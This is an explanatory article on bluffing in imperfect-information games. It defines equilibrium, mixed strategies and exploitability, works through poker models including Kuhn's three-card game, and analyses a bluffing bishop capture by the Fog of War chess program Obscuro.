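# Bluffing and exploiting an opponent's ignorance in game-playing AI

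## Hidden information, mixed strategies and equilibrium

In some games a player can profit from what the opponent cannot see. In Fog of War chess, for example, each player sees only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to. A white bishop might capture a pawn that Black has guarded, with no white piece protecting the bishop. If Black could see the whole board, Black would take the bishop. But Black does not know where the white queen is. If it is behind the bishop, Black might lose a queen by taking the bishop, so Black leaves the bishop alone and White keeps the pawn. White's capture is a bluff, an action that would lose if the opponent knew the hidden facts. It works because White makes the same capture when the bishop is protected.

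Programs make moves like this, and the best of them now play better than any human. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2026) describes Obscuro, the program behind the bishop capture, which won 16 of 20 games against the top-ranked human player of Fog of War chess. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) presents Ataraxos, which plays Stratego, a board game in which two armies face each other with their ranks concealed. Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. Neither program adapted to its opponent, and Niemeijer knew in advance that Ataraxos would not. Any advantage these programs gain by bluffing therefore does not come from spotting a human weakness. Explaining it requires a few terms from game theory.

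### The terms, in one small game

Ann hides a coin in her left or right hand, and Bob guesses which. Ann pays him 1 if he is right, and he pays her 1 if he is wrong. This is a version of the textbook game matching pennies, and it is enough to define the terms that follow.

A game has *imperfect information* when at least one player does not know everything that has happened so far, as when Bob does not know which hand Ann chose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) distinguishes this from incomplete information, which is uncertainty about the game itself, such as who is playing, which actions are available or what the payoffs are. A player in fog-of-war chess knows all of these things and is uncertain only about the opponent's moves.

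An *information set* is all the situations a player cannot tell apart, given what that player has seen and done. Bob's contains two situations, one with the coin in Ann's left hand and one with it in her right. Since he cannot tell them apart, he cannot plan to say "left" in one and "right" in the other. A *belief* is the set of probabilities a player gives to the situations in an information set. If Bob thinks Ann favours her left hand, he might put 70% on the left. His belief about the coin therefore depends on what he thinks Ann's habits are.

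A strategy specifies what a player will do at every information set. In a pure strategy, the player has a single move for each one. In a *mixed strategy*, the player chooses among moves at random with set probabilities, for example left 70% of the time and right 30%. Theorists disagree about what mixing means for human players. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts the view that people really do randomise with the view that the probabilities only describe their opponents' uncertainty. This is simpler for a program, which can draw a random number and move accordingly.

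A *best response* is a strategy that earns the most against a given opposing strategy. If Ann hides the coin on the left 70% of the time, Bob's best response is to say "left" every time, which earns him an average of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 a round.

An *equilibrium*, or Nash equilibrium, is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In the coin game, Ann and Bob each choose either hand half the time. If Ann does this, Bob finds the coin half the time whatever he says, so he can't gain by changing, and the same goes for Ann. With any other pair of frequencies, at least one of them could gain by changing. The game has no equilibrium in pure strategies, because whoever is losing would want to switch hands. But Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022) point out in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* that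 games of imperfect information always have an equilibrium if players may mix.

The coin game is also zero-sum, meaning that what one player wins, the other loses. In a two-player zero-sum game, each player can guarantee a certain average result whatever the other does, and this result is called the *value of the game*. The coin game has value 0. Such a game can have several equilibria, but they all yield the same value, even if each player uses a strategy from a different one. Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues (2023), in *Student of Games*, call equilibrium play "perfect defence" for this reason. With three or more players the guarantee means much less, which is one reason so much of the research concerns two-player games.

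*Exploitability* is how much a strategy loses, relative to the value of the game, against its best response. Ann's 70–30 strategy has an exploitability of 0.4. Always hiding the coin on the left has an exploitability of 1, the highest possible here, and the even mixture has an exploitability of 0. (Schmid and colleagues apply the measure to a pair of strategies and take the average over the two players.)

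### Not seeing the position and not playing well

Bob may not know the state of the game, meaning which hand holds the coin. Separately, he may not know how to play well.

If Bob peeks, he names the correct hand every time, and Ann loses 1 a round. If he cannot peek, Ann breaks even by choosing each hand at random with equal probability, however well Bob plays. Concealment is therefore worth 1 a round to her. This is an *information advantage*, the gain a player makes because the opponent cannot observe something, even if the opponent plays perfectly.

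Now suppose that Bob cannot peek but says "left" 60% of the time. Ann can put the coin in her right hand every round and win 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average. If Bob mixed evenly, she would average zero. Departing from equilibrium to profit from a particular opponent's mistakes is called *exploitative play*. It is risky because Bob may catch on and say "right" every time, and Ann would then lose 1 a round.

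Equilibrium theory assumes that players may not know the state of the game but do know how to play well. To work out what Ann can guarantee, we assume that Bob knows her entire strategy, including its probabilities, and chooses his best response to it. Only the coin is hidden from him. Theorists make a similar assumption in Bayesian games, where players are unsure of one another's payoffs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, players in those models do not consider that an opponent might choose irrationally.

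Equilibrium players can still gain from an opponent's mistakes. If Black leaves a queen where White can see and take it, White can do so without departing from equilibrium. In the coin game, however, Ann breaks even if she mixes evenly, no matter how badly Bob plays. She can earn the 0.2 only by changing her mix to exploit him.

### Three games with hidden pieces

Jens Bæk Nielsen and Torben Osted proposed Fog of War chess in 1989 under the name dark chess. The pieces move as in ordinary chess, but after every move each player sees only their own pieces and the squares these can legally move to, including anything on those squares. A player whose pawn is blocked by an enemy piece can tell that something is in the way, but not what it is unless another of their pieces could capture it. According to chess.com's rules page, *Fog Of War Chess*, a player who loses a piece does not see what took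 it unless another of their pieces can move to that square.

The game has no check or checkmate. It ends when someone captures a king, and players get no warning that theirs is under attack. A player may move the king onto an attacked square or castle through an attack. If a player's only legal moves put the king on attacked squares, they must make one of those moves and lose. In ordinary chess, this position would be a draw by stalemate. Despite the fog, players always know their legal moves, because they see exactly the squares their pieces can reach.

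Information sets in this game can be enormous. Zhang and Sandholm imagine a game in which all sixteen pawns block one another in the middle of the board, while each side moves its other pieces around the three ranks behind its pawns. Black's light-squared bishop then has 12 possible squares, and the dark-squared bishop has another 12. The queen, king, two knights and two rooks can occupy the remaining 22 squares in 22·21·20·19·18·17/4 ways, dividing by 4 because the two knights are interchangeable, as are the two rooks. Multiplying these counts gives about 2 billion positions that White cannot tell apart. Real games seldom come close to that number, because both players try to find out where the other's pieces are. Across 1,000 test games, the average number of possible positions was 17,264. The number can also jump from hundreds to millions and back within a few moves.

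Hidden information changes even simple chess endings. Stannat (2026) proved that in fog-of-war chess, a king and queen or a king and two rooks can always force a win against a lone king. A king and one rook cannot force a win from at least some starting positions, although beginners learn to win that ending in ordinary chess. A forced win is certain whatever the lone king does, so the result leaves open how often the side with the rook could win using a strategy that might fail.

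Kriegspiel is older, dating from 1899, and descends from a war game that the Prussian army used for training. The players sit at separate boards, each seeing only their own pieces, while a referee keeps the true position on a third. According to *Deep Synoptic Monte Carlo Planning in Reconnaissance Blind Chess* (2021), a paper on a related variant, players learn about the other side only through captures, announcements of check, and attempts at illegal moves. Unlike in Fog of War chess, players do not know which of their moves are legal, and can find out by trying them. If a move is illegal, the referee rejects it and the player tries another, now knowing a little more about the position. For example, if a rook cannot move from one end of an apparently open file to the other, something is in the way. Captures and checks also give the opponent information.

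In Stratego, players can see where their opponent's pieces are but not their identities. Each player arranges 40 pieces on the first four rows of their side of a ten-by-ten board. There are more than 10<sup>33</sup> possible arrangements, as Sokota and colleagues note, compared with 1,326 possible hands in Texas hold'em poker. Players take turns moving one piece, normally by a single square forwards, backwards or sideways. When a piece moves onto an enemy piece, both are revealed and the lower-ranked one leaves the board. If their ranks are equal, both leave. A player wins by capturing the enemy Flag or leaving the opponent without a legal move.

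Two pieces with special powers matter for bluffing. The Spy is the weakest piece that can move, but it wins if it attacks the 10, the highest rank on the board. A player with a 10 therefore has reason to be wary of any unknown piece that comes close. The Scout can travel any number of empty squares in a straight line. No other piece can cross three squares in one move, so an attentive opponent who sees a piece do so will know at once that it is a Scout.

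In Stratego, only a Scout can move more than one square in a turn. An opponent who watches a piece move three squares at once and still treats it as a possible 10 has made a mistake, because they have enough evidence to rule that out. An information advantage covers only what an opponent could not deduce from their observations.

### Why a predictable player has no fog

Fog of War chess has no element of chance. Both players know the starting position, and everything hidden afterwards results from the players' moves. A pure strategy is therefore disastrous if the opponent knows it, because the opponent can work out where every piece is.

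Suppose White always plays the same move in the same circumstances, and Black knows White's rule. Black then knows White's first move without seeing it. Black also knows their own reply, so they can work out the position and exactly which squares White can see. Applying White's rule to that information gives White's second move. By repeating this process, Black can know where every white piece stands on every turn, while White still sees only part of the board. Zhang and Sandholm write that such an opponent would "essentially be playing regular chess", and they expect any competent one to win quickly.

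Predictable play is less of a problem in poker, because the shuffle hides cards whatever the players do. Small poker endgames even have near-optimal strategies that involve no randomness. In Stratego, as in Fog of War chess, the hidden information comes from the players' own choices. If a player always uses the same setup, an opponent who remembers it from the last game knows where all 40 pieces start. An opponent could plausibly learn a fixed strategy. The top-ranked human played ten games against Obscuro on one day and ten on the next, with a night in between to study the first ten.

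If White randomises its moves, Black can know the probability of each move and still not know which one White played. A predictable player would give that information away. Obscuro therefore varies its opening. In 10,000 games as White, it advanced the queen's pawn two squares 66.4% of the time, advanced the c-pawn two squares 29.6% of the time, and played one of four other moves in the remaining games.

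An ending with only the two kings, which is a draw in ordinary chess, shows how mixing helps in fog of war chess. The black king starts on a8 and the white king on c6, with White to move and both players aware of the position. White can move to b6 or c7, and Black cannot see either square. Black's only safe square is b8 if White is on b6, and a7 if White is on c7, so Black has to guess, as Bob does with the coin. If White chooses between the two squares at random, Black guesses wrong at least half the time and immediately loses the king. Zhang and Sandholm put the position's value for White at more than 1/2, on a scale where a draw is 0 and a certain win is 1, because White keeps some winning chances even after a correct guess.

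If White always went to b6 and Black knew it, Black would step to b8 and be safe for the moment. The same move from the same position would no longer threaten to win at once. The value of moving to b6 therefore depends on how often White would have gone to c7 instead. In ordinary chess, a player can judge a move by the position it leads to, but with hidden information, as Sokota and colleagues explain, the value of a decision also depends on what the player would have done in circumstances that never arose.

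## Why optimal play includes bluffing

Bluffing makes sense even against a computer programmed to play perfectly, which cannot be frightened. *When to Hold Em* (2021), an introduction to simplified poker, imagines such an opponent to test the common explanation that bluffing works by frightening people into mistakes. Poker is the easiest game in which to see why bluffing still makes sense against this opponent, because the calculations are short.

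In poker, the *pot* is the money already at stake. A player who *bets* adds money to the pot, and the opponent must *call* by matching the bet or *fold* and give up the pot. A player who *checks* declines to bet.

John von Neumann was working on the mathematics of poker by 1926, and he and Oskar Morgenstern gave the game a long chapter in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), the founding book of game theory. Guazzini and Vilone's *The emergence of bluff in poker-like games* (2009) quotes the two motives they saw for bluffing. One is "the desire to give a (false) impression of strength in (real) weakness". A player with a poor hand bets and wins the pot when an opponent folds a better one. The other is the desire to give "a (false) impression of weakness" when the hand is strong. Opponents will fold to anyone who bets only good hands, so those hands will win very little. A player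 who sometimes bets poor hands gives opponents a reason to call, so the good hands win more. *Bayesian Poker* (2013), which describes a poker-playing program, treats this as the strategic purpose of bluffing and quotes von Neumann and Morgenstern's phrase for it, "to create uncertainty in [the] opponent's mind".

### A betting game, worked in full

Ann and Bob are playing for a pot of P. Ann's hand is equally likely to beat Bob's or lose to it, and only she knows which. She can check, in which case the better hand wins the pot, or bet B. If she bets, Bob can fold, which gives her the pot, or call, in which case the better hand wins the pot and both bets.

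In *The Endgame in Poker*, Ferguson and Ferguson analyse a general version of this game and give an example from five-card stud. One player shows a 5, 6, 7 and 8 and has one card face down. The opponent shows a 2, a 3 and two kings. The first player wins with a straight if the face-down card is a 4 or a 9, and otherwise loses. The example does not fit the model exactly, because the players may disagree about how likely the straight is, and the opponent's own face-down card gives a little information about it.

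The analysis is simplest if we treat the money in the pot as belonging to nobody. If Ann bets, she wins P if Bob folds, wins P + B if he calls and her hand is strong, and loses B if he calls and her hand is weak. She should bet every strong hand, because she then wins at least the pot and may win more. We still need to work out how often Ann should bet a weak hand and how often Bob should call.

Suppose the pot and the bet are both 1. These are Ann's average winnings if both players stick to simple policies:

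| | Bob always folds to a bet | Bob always calls |
|---|---|---|
| Ann never bluffs | 0.5 | 1 |
| Ann always bluffs | 1 | 0.5 |

If Ann always bluffs and Bob always calls, for instance, she wins 2 half the time and loses 1 half the time, an average of 0.5. No square of the table is stable. If Ann never bluffs, Bob should fold whenever she bets. Kroer and Sandholm (2020), in *Limited Lookahead in Imperfect-Information Games*, call betting only the good hands "too transparent" for this reason. But if Bob always folds, Ann should always bluff. Bob should then always call, and Ann should then stop bluffing. As in the coin game, the equilibrium has to be mixed, though Bob is now trying to guess Ann's policy instead of her hand.

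To find it, let q be the share of Ann's bets that are bluffs. When Bob calls, he wins P + B with probability q and loses B with probability 1 − q. When he folds, he gets nothing. Calling and folding are equally good for him when

q(P + B) = (1 − q)B, which gives **q = B/(P + 2B)**.

Now let c be the frequency with which Bob calls. A bluff wins P with probability 1 − c and loses B with probability c, while checking a weak hand earns nothing. Bluffing and checking are equally good for Ann when

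(1 − c)P = cB, which gives **c = P/(P + B)**.

When the pot and the bet are both 1, a third of Ann's bets are bluffs and Bob calls half the time. Ann is weak as often as she is strong, so she gets this proportion by betting all of her strong hands and half of her weak ones. *Most Important Fundamental Rule of Poker Strategy* (Ganzfried and Chiswick, 2019) solves a version with numbered cards, in which the bettor has a 10 or a 1 and the defender always has a card in between. The bettor's equilibrium strategy is the same as Ann's, always betting the 10 and betting the 1 half the time.

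In eight typical rounds, Ann has four strong hands and bets them all. Bob calls two of these bets, and Ann wins 2 each time. He folds to the other two, and she wins 1 each time. Of her four weak hands, she checks two and gets nothing. She bets the other two, winning 1 when Bob folds to one bet and losing 1 when he calls the other. Her total is 4 + 2 + 0 + 1 − 1 = 6, an average of 0.75 a round.

If the cards were face up, Bob would fold to every strong bet and call every bluff, so Ann would not bluff. She would win the pot of 1 with her strong hands and nothing with her weak ones, an average of 0.5. Her information advantage, the amount she gains because Bob can't see her hand, is therefore 0.25 a round.

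Bigger bets change the frequencies and increase the advantage. With a pot of 1:

| Bet | Share of bets that are bluffs | How often Bob calls | Ann's average | Gain over open cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1/4 | 2/3 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 2/5 | 1/3 | 0.83 | 0.33 |

Ferguson and Ferguson report Cutler's result that the bettor may as well always bet the maximum. They also warn against betting different amounts with strong and weak hands, since the opponent may be able to read the hand from the bet size.

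### Why each player makes the other indifferent

Both formulas came from setting the payoffs of two of a player's options equal. Ferguson and Ferguson call this the Indifference Principle. If the opponent's optimal strategy mixes several options, a player should play so that the opponent does equally well with each of them.

Ann wants Bob to be indifferent between calling and folding because otherwise he would pick whichever was worse for her. Suppose she bets a fraction x of her weak hands, with the pot and bet still at 1. She averages 0.5 + 0.5x if Bob always folds and 1 − 0.5x if he always calls. If Bob knows x, he will choose the policy that gives her less, which is folding when x is below 1/2 and calling when it is above. Her best choice is therefore x = 1/2, where the two amounts are equal and she averages 0.75 whatever he does.

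Under this principle, each player's frequencies depend on the other player's risks and rewards. Ann's share of bluffs depends on the odds Bob gets when he calls, and Bob's calling frequency depends on the odds Ann gets when she bluffs. Bob's frequency does not depend on how often Ann is dealt a strong hand. In an example from Friedman's *Optimal Bluffing Strategies in Poker* (1971), the potential bluffer has a winning hand only a quarter of the time, the bet is the size of the pot, and the potential bluffer should bluff with one weak hand in six. Because weak hands are three times as common as strong ones, bluffs still make up a third of all bets, and the opponent should still call half the time.

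This stops being true if strong hands are common enough, which for a pot-sized bet means more than two in three. Even if Ann bets every weak hand, bluffs then make up less than a third of her bets, so she bets them all and Bob always folds. For example, if she has a strong hand 75% of the time, calling would win Bob 2 a quarter of the time and lose him 1 the rest of the time, an average loss of 0.25. Ann therefore wins the pot every round, though with the cards face up she would win it only three quarters of the time.

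In poker with more varied hands, P/(P + B) is a starting point for how often the defender should call. Poker players call it the *minimum defence frequency*, because a defender who calls less often may let the bettor profit from bluffing with any weak hand. Ganzfried and Chiswick solved 100,000 games with a ten-card deck, a pot-sized bet and randomly generated odds of being dealt each card. The formula gives a calling frequency of 0.5 in every game, but the single number that best fitted the equilibrium frequencies was 0.466. The defender generally called less when the bettor's cards were likely to be better. In the extreme case where the bettor always has a 10 and the defender always has a 1, the defender should never call.

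### Correct beliefs and a loss all the same

Bob has made no error. He knows how often Ann bluffs, so when she bets, he assigns a probability of one third to her hand being weak, and over many rounds he is right. This doesn't help him, because if he calls, he wins 2 a third of the time and loses 1 two thirds of the time, which averages zero, the same as folding. He loses 0.25 a round compared with open cards because he doesn't know which bets are bluffs, so it is still an open question whether Ann has deceived him.

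Over the eight rounds, Ann's two bluffs earned 1 and lost 1, so they contributed nothing directly. Her total was 6 instead of 4 because Bob called two strong bets that he would have folded to if he had seen her cards. All of her gain therefore came from getting strong hands called, a motive for bluffing that von Neumann and Morgenstern identified.

If Bob had folded to all six bets, Ann would have won 1 each time, for the same total of 6. The strong hands would have earned no more than with open cards, and the extra 2 would have come from weak hands winning the pot. If he had called all six, she would have won 8 with the strong hands and lost 2 with the bluffs, again for a total of 6. Bob's response affects which of the two motives Ann profits from, but not how much she profits.

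The advantage grows if there is more betting to come. Ferguson and Ferguson also solve a game in which a player whose bet has been called can bet again. If the pot is 1, bets are pot-sized and the bettor is strong a quarter of the time, the bettor averages 0.25 with open cards, 0.375 with hidden cards and one round of betting, and about 0.56 with hidden cards and two rounds. In the two-round game, the bettor also bluffs more at the start, with five in twelve weak hands instead of one in six. If the opponent calls, the bettor gives up on three fifths of these bluffs and bets again with the rest, so bluffs are again a third of all bets in the last round. The early bluffs work partly because an opponent who calls may face another, larger bet.

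### Kuhn's three-card poker

*A Simplified Two-Person Poker* (Kuhn, 1950) describes a game in which both players have a secret, unlike the betting game, where only one does. Each player puts one unit into the pot and draws a card from a deck of three, numbered 1, 2 and 3. The first player then bets one unit or passes. After a bet, the second player calls or folds. After a pass, the second player can also pass, or can bet, in which case the first player calls or folds. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

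A player facing a bet should always call with the 3, which cannot lose, and never with the 1, which cannot win. Betting the 2 gains little, because an opponent with the 1 will fold and an opponent with the 3 will call. The harder decisions are how often to bluff with the 1, how often to call with the 2, and whether the first player should bet the 3 at once or pass and hope that the opponent bets.

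The second player has only one equilibrium strategy. After a pass, they always bet with the 3 and bet with the 1 a third of the time. After a bet, they call with the 2 a third of the time.

The first player has a family of equilibrium strategies, one for each γ from 0 to 1, where γ is the probability of betting the 3 straight away. The player must then bet the 1 with probability γ/3 and, after passing with the 2, call a bet with probability γ/3 + 1/3. At γ = 0, the player opens every hand with a pass, so never bluffs, and calls with the 2 a third of the time. At γ = 1, the player always bets the 3, bluffs with the 1 a third of the time, and calls with the 2 two thirds of the time.

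These fractions follow from the formulas for the betting game. The pot is 2 and the bet is 1, so a quarter of the bets should be bluffs and the opponent should call two thirds of the time. A player holding the 2 knows that the bettor was equally likely to draw the 1 or the 3, so if the bettor bets the 1 a third as often as the 3, a quarter of the bets this player faces are bluffs.

A first player who bluffs with the 1 is equally likely to face the 2 or the 3. The second player always calls with the 3 and calls a third of the time with the 2, so the probability of a call is 1/2 + 1/2·1/3 = 2/3. When the second player bluffs, the first player must also call two thirds of the time. The more often the first player bets the 3 at once, the fewer 3s remain among the hands that passed, so the first player's calling frequency with the 2 must rise with γ.

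The value of the game to the first player is −1/18, a loss of one unit every eighteen hands on average. This is easy to check at γ = 0. Over the six possible deals, the first player averages:

- −1 with the 1, against either card
- +2/3 with the 2 against the 1, and −4/3 with the 2 against the 3
- +4/3 with the 3 against the 1, and +1 with the 3 against the 2

The six results add up to −1/3, which gives an average of −1/18 for the first player. With open cards the game would be even, since each player has the higher card half the time. Kuhn suggests that the first player is at a disadvantage because they must act first. Players can cancel out this disadvantage by taking turns going first. Schmid (2021) points out in *Search in Imperfect Information Games* that someone who plays an equilibrium strategy from both seats of such a game cannot lose on average to anyone.

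The first player can avoid bluffing by choosing γ = 0, but the second player must bluff in equilibrium. This changes with the size of the bet relative to the ante (the amount each player puts in at the start). If the bet is larger than the ante but less than twice as large, the first player never bluffs and always passes with the 3, while the second player still bluffs. If the bet is exactly twice the ante, Kuhn finds an equilibrium in which nobody bluffs. A player with the 1 would have to risk 2 to win a pot of 2, so the bluff would need to succeed at least half the time to break even. An opponent who has not yet acted holds the 3 half the time and will call with it, so the bluff can at best break even.

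### Which hands to bluff with

Most real hands are neither certain winners nor certain losers. In von Neumann's model, each player's hand is a random number between 0 and 1, and the higher number wins. Both players put 1 unit into the pot. Ann, who acts first, then either checks or bets a fixed amount. If she bets, Bob can call or fold.

*von Neumann and Newman Pokers with Finite Decks* (2024) explains why Bob should call only with hands above a cut-off, while Ann should bet with her weakest hands as well as her strongest. This differs from the common-sense strategy, in which both players use a single cut-off. If the bet is 2, the size of the pot, Bob should call with hands above 5/9 and fold the rest. Ann should bet with hands above 7/9 or below 1/9 and check with those in between. She earns an average of 1/9 a round. She bluffs with 1/9 of her possible hands and makes strong bets with 2/9,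 so bluffs are again one third of her bets.

Ann bluffs with her worst hands, which many people find surprising. Ferguson and Ferguson explain in *On the Borel and von Neumann Poker Models* that a bluff will probably lose if Bob calls, whichever weak hand Ann holds. But a hand of 0.4 has a fair chance of winning if she checks, and a hand of 0.05 has almost none, so she gives up less by bluffing with the 0.05.

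That small chance of winning by checking also affects Bob. He calls with 4/9 of his hands, slightly less than the half given by P/(P + B). Ann's best bluffing hand is 1/9, which would win the pot of 2 one time in nine if she checked. For her to be indifferent between bluffing and checking with that hand, a bluff has to earn 2/9 on average instead of zero, so Bob has to fold slightly more often. In a similar model that Émile Borel published in 1938, a player who does not bet loses the pot outright. A weak hand then has no chance of winning without a bet, and Bob calls exactly half the time when the bet is the same size.

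In von Neumann's model, Ann doesn't randomize her bets because the random hands already keep Bob uncertain. Some theorists doubt that bluffing generally works this way. In *Bluffing as a mixed strategy*, Norman shows that von Neumann and Morgenstern's equilibrium disappears if the first player can choose among many bet sizes. Norman offers a modified solution for that case, in which the first player bluffs at random with weak hands. In both solutions, a bet could come from a strong or a weak hand.

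Players can also conceal strength by not betting. In one of Ganzfried and Chiswick's games, each player is equally likely to draw any card from 1 to 10, and the second player can bet after a check. In the equilibrium they computed, the first player always bets the 9, bets the 2 half the time, and checks everything else, including the 10. Poker players call checking such a strong card slow-playing. Because the first player also checks many weaker cards, the check doesn't reveal the 10, and an opponent who bets against it will lose the bet.

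### Whether a bluff that gets called was a mistake

When Bob calls Ann's bluff in the betting game, she loses 1. If she had checked, she would have lost nothing, so her bluff can seem like a mistake.

She would have checked if she had known Bob was going to call, but she had to decide before he did, and he calls only half the time. The bluff wins 1 as often as it loses 1, so on average it does as well as a check. It would not be a good sign either if Bob never called her bluffs. He can't tell them from her strong bets, so he would be folding to those too, and her strong hands would win only the pot.

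Ferguson and Ferguson call a strategy a mistake if the opponent has an equilibrium strategy that earns more against it than the value of the game. Checking strong hands in the betting game is a mistake because Ann wins 1 with each of them, when betting would have won her an average of 1.5. Bluffing with middling hands instead of the worst ones is also a mistake in von Neumann's model. The definition does not depend on how a particular hand turns out, so a bluff is not a mistake just because Bob calls it.

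By this definition, though, never bluffing isn't a mistake in the betting game either. As long as Bob keeps calling half the time, Ann still averages 0.75, earning 1.5 with each strong hand and nothing with each weak one. She does worse only if Bob notices and starts to fold whenever she bets, which lowers her average to 0.5. Never bluffing therefore has an exploitability of 0.25, equal to her entire information advantage. Bluffing every time has the same exploitability, because Bob can respond by always calling. Betting half her weak hands protects her from both responses, though she will lose some of those bets when Bob calls. If he called eight bluffs out of every ten, she would do better to stop bluffing him, but she can learn almost nothing about that rate from a single call.

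## Bluffing with an unprotected piece

Obscuro's bishop capture works like Ann's bluffs in the betting game, except that the players risk pieces instead of money. The capture comes from one of the 10,000 games that Obscuro played against itself. Chess players write it as Bxd6, which means that a bishop takes whatever is on d6. The d is the file, or column, lettered a to h from White's left, and the 6 is the rank, or row, counted from White's side.

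According to Zhang and Sandholm, White knew the exact position and therefore knew that Black could recapture on d6. The white queen was not on d1, but Black could not rule out that it was. From d1, the queen would have protected the bishop along the d-file.

Black can see the bishop because the black queen could capture it, but a queen's view along a line ends at the first piece it meets. For example, a black queen on d8 would show Black the bishop on d6 but nothing behind it. Black therefore knows that the queen can capture the bishop but not whether the bishop is protected, just as Bob sees Ann's bet but not her hand. White knew the position and was uncertain only about how Black would reply.

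### What the capture earns

Zhang and Sandholm give no numbers for this position. The toy model below is not theirs and only illustrates the reasoning. It uses the standard piece values (pawn 1, bishop 3, queen 9) and assumes that the bishop captures a pawn. Black can then take the bishop with its queen or leave it. Black knows how often the white queen protects the bishop in positions like this one, but not whether it does now.

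These are White's gains from capturing:

| | Black leaves the bishop | Black takes the bishop |
|---|---|---|
| White's queen protects it | +1 | +7 |
| Nothing protects it | +1 | −2 |

If Black takes an unprotected bishop, White has won a pawn and lost a bishop, for a total of 1 − 3 = −2. If the bishop is protected, White also wins the black queen, for a total of 1 − 3 + 9 = +7. If White doesn't capture the pawn, the total is 0.

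Let q be the share of these captures that are bluffs. If Black always takes the bishop, White averages −2q + 7(1 − q) = 7 − 9q. If Black never takes it, White gets 1. Black wants to minimize White's result, so Black should leave the bishop alone if 7 − 9q > 1, or q < 2/3. At q = 2/3, Black does equally well either way.

Now suppose the queen protects the bishop half the time. White can then capture every time. Only half of the captures are bluffs, so Black should never take the bishop, and White wins a pawn in every game. If both players could see the whole board, White would capture only when the queen protected the bishop and would win half a pawn on average. The information advantage is therefore half a pawn.

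If the queen protects the bishop only a fifth of the time, White can no longer capture every time, because four fifths of the captures would be bluffs and Black would always take the bishop. White has to bluff less often, so that bluffs make up only two thirds of the captures. Black has to take the bishop often enough to stop White from bluffing more. If Black takes it with probability c, a bluff earns (1 − c) − 2c = 1 − 3c on average. When c = 1/3, this equals the 0 that White gets for not capturing.

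In 15 typical games of this kind, the queen protects the bishop in three. White captures in all three. Black takes the bishop in one of them, and White gains 7 pawns in that game and 1 in each of the other two, for a total of 9. In the other 12 games, White bluffs six times. White gains 1 pawn in each of the four games where Black leaves the bishop alone and loses 2 in each of the two where Black takes it, so the bluffs add 0. White's total is therefore 9 pawns, an average of 0.6 a game. With open positions, White would win three pawns in 15 games, an average of 0.2.

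| How often the queen protects the bishop | How often White captures without protection | How often Black takes the bishop | White's average | With open positions | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/5 | always | never | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 1/2 | always | never | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1/3 | always | at most 1/3 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 1/5 | half the time | 1/3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

White gains the most from the fog when the queen protects the bishop a third of the time, which is just often enough for White to bluff at every opportunity. If the queen were never there, Black would always take the bishop and White would gain nothing.

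The table shows both of von Neumann and Morgenstern's motives for bluffing. When the queen protects the bishop half the time, all of White's extra profit comes from bluffs that Black does not challenge. When the queen protects it a fifth of the time, the bluffs break even, and the extra profit comes from the black queens that White wins when Black guesses wrong.

### Why a queen at risk allows more bluffs

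In the betting game, bluffs could not make up two thirds of Ann's bets. However large her bet, fewer than half of her bets can be bluffs, because Bob stands to win more by calling than he risks. If she is bluffing, he wins the pot and her bet, and if she isn't, he loses only his own bet.

The chess position closely resembles a bet of 2 into a pot of 1. White tries to win a pawn and risks a net loss of 2, so the defender should call one time in three in both games. Black gains 3 by taking an unprotected bishop, as Bob does by calling a bluff. But Bob loses only 2 by calling a strong hand, while Black loses 6 by taking a protected bishop, because that gives up a queen for a bishop. Bob should therefore start calling once bluffs exceed two fifths of Ann's bets, while Black should wait until they exceed two thirds of White's captures. The thresholds differ because a poker player calls by matching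 the bet, while a chess defender may have to risk something much more valuable than the attacker did.

The bluff therefore depends on which piece Black can recapture with:

| Black's recapturing piece | White's result if the bishop is protected | Largest share of bluffs that Black should tolerate |
|---|---|---|
| Queen | +7 | 2/3 |
| Rook (worth 5) | +3 | 2/5 |
| Knight or bishop | +1 | 0 |
| Pawn | −1 | Black should always recapture |

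If Black recaptures with a rook, the numbers are the same as in the poker bet. But recapturing with a knight risks nothing, since the worst outcome is an even trade of knight for bishop, so White cannot bluff profitably. Similarly, *Fog of War*, a chess.com blog post by SavageOppress that includes interviews with leading players, advises that when two pieces can recapture, it is almost always better to use the less important one.

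The pawn's value doesn't affect the two-thirds limit, because Black has lost the pawn whatever happens next, but it does affect how often Black should recapture. Zelfmat, the top-ranked player at the slower "rapid" time control when SavageOppress interviewed him, considers a free pawn much stronger in Fog of War chess than in ordinary chess. If a pawn were worth 2, White would have more to gain from each bluff, and Black would have to take the bishop two times in three to discourage bluffing.

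### White chose where the queen stands

Most importantly, the model leaves out that White chose where to put the queen, whereas Ann has no control over her cards. The probability that the queen protects the bishop is therefore part of White's strategy, but the model treats it as fixed.

Economists have studied similar situations. *Signaling Private Choices* (In and Wright, 2018) analyses games in which the player who sends a signal also chose the hidden fact behind it. For example, a company may privately choose a product's quality and then set a price that customers can see. These games tend to have many equilibria, and much of the paper is about how to pick out the reasonable ones. Having many equilibria is less of a problem in a two-player zero-sum game like chess, because they all have the same value.

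The toy model can include White's choice of whether to keep the queen behind the bishop. If doing so had no drawback, White would always do it and never need to bluff. But the queen is usually needed elsewhere. Suppose that keeping it on d1 is as bad for White as losing a pawn. With open positions, capturing on d6 would then gain White nothing, because winning the pawn would only make up for keeping the queen on d1.

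In the fog, White can put the queen behind the bishop a third of the time and always capture. Moving the queen there takes time worth one pawn. If Black never takes the bishop, White averages 1 − 1/3 = 2/3 of a pawn. If Black always takes it, White gets 7 − 1 = 6 pawns a third of the time and −2 otherwise, which also averages 2/3. Either way, White gains two thirds of a pawn on average from a capture that would be worth nothing if Black could see the board.

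The share of bluffs is still two thirds because Black's risks have not changed. But Black now needs to take the bishop only one time in nine. White can respond to a suspicious opponent by protecting the bishop more often, so Black can take it less often and still make bluffing no better than protecting it.

As with Ann's coin, Black's belief about the queen depends on White's habits, including how often the queen is still on d1 at this stage.

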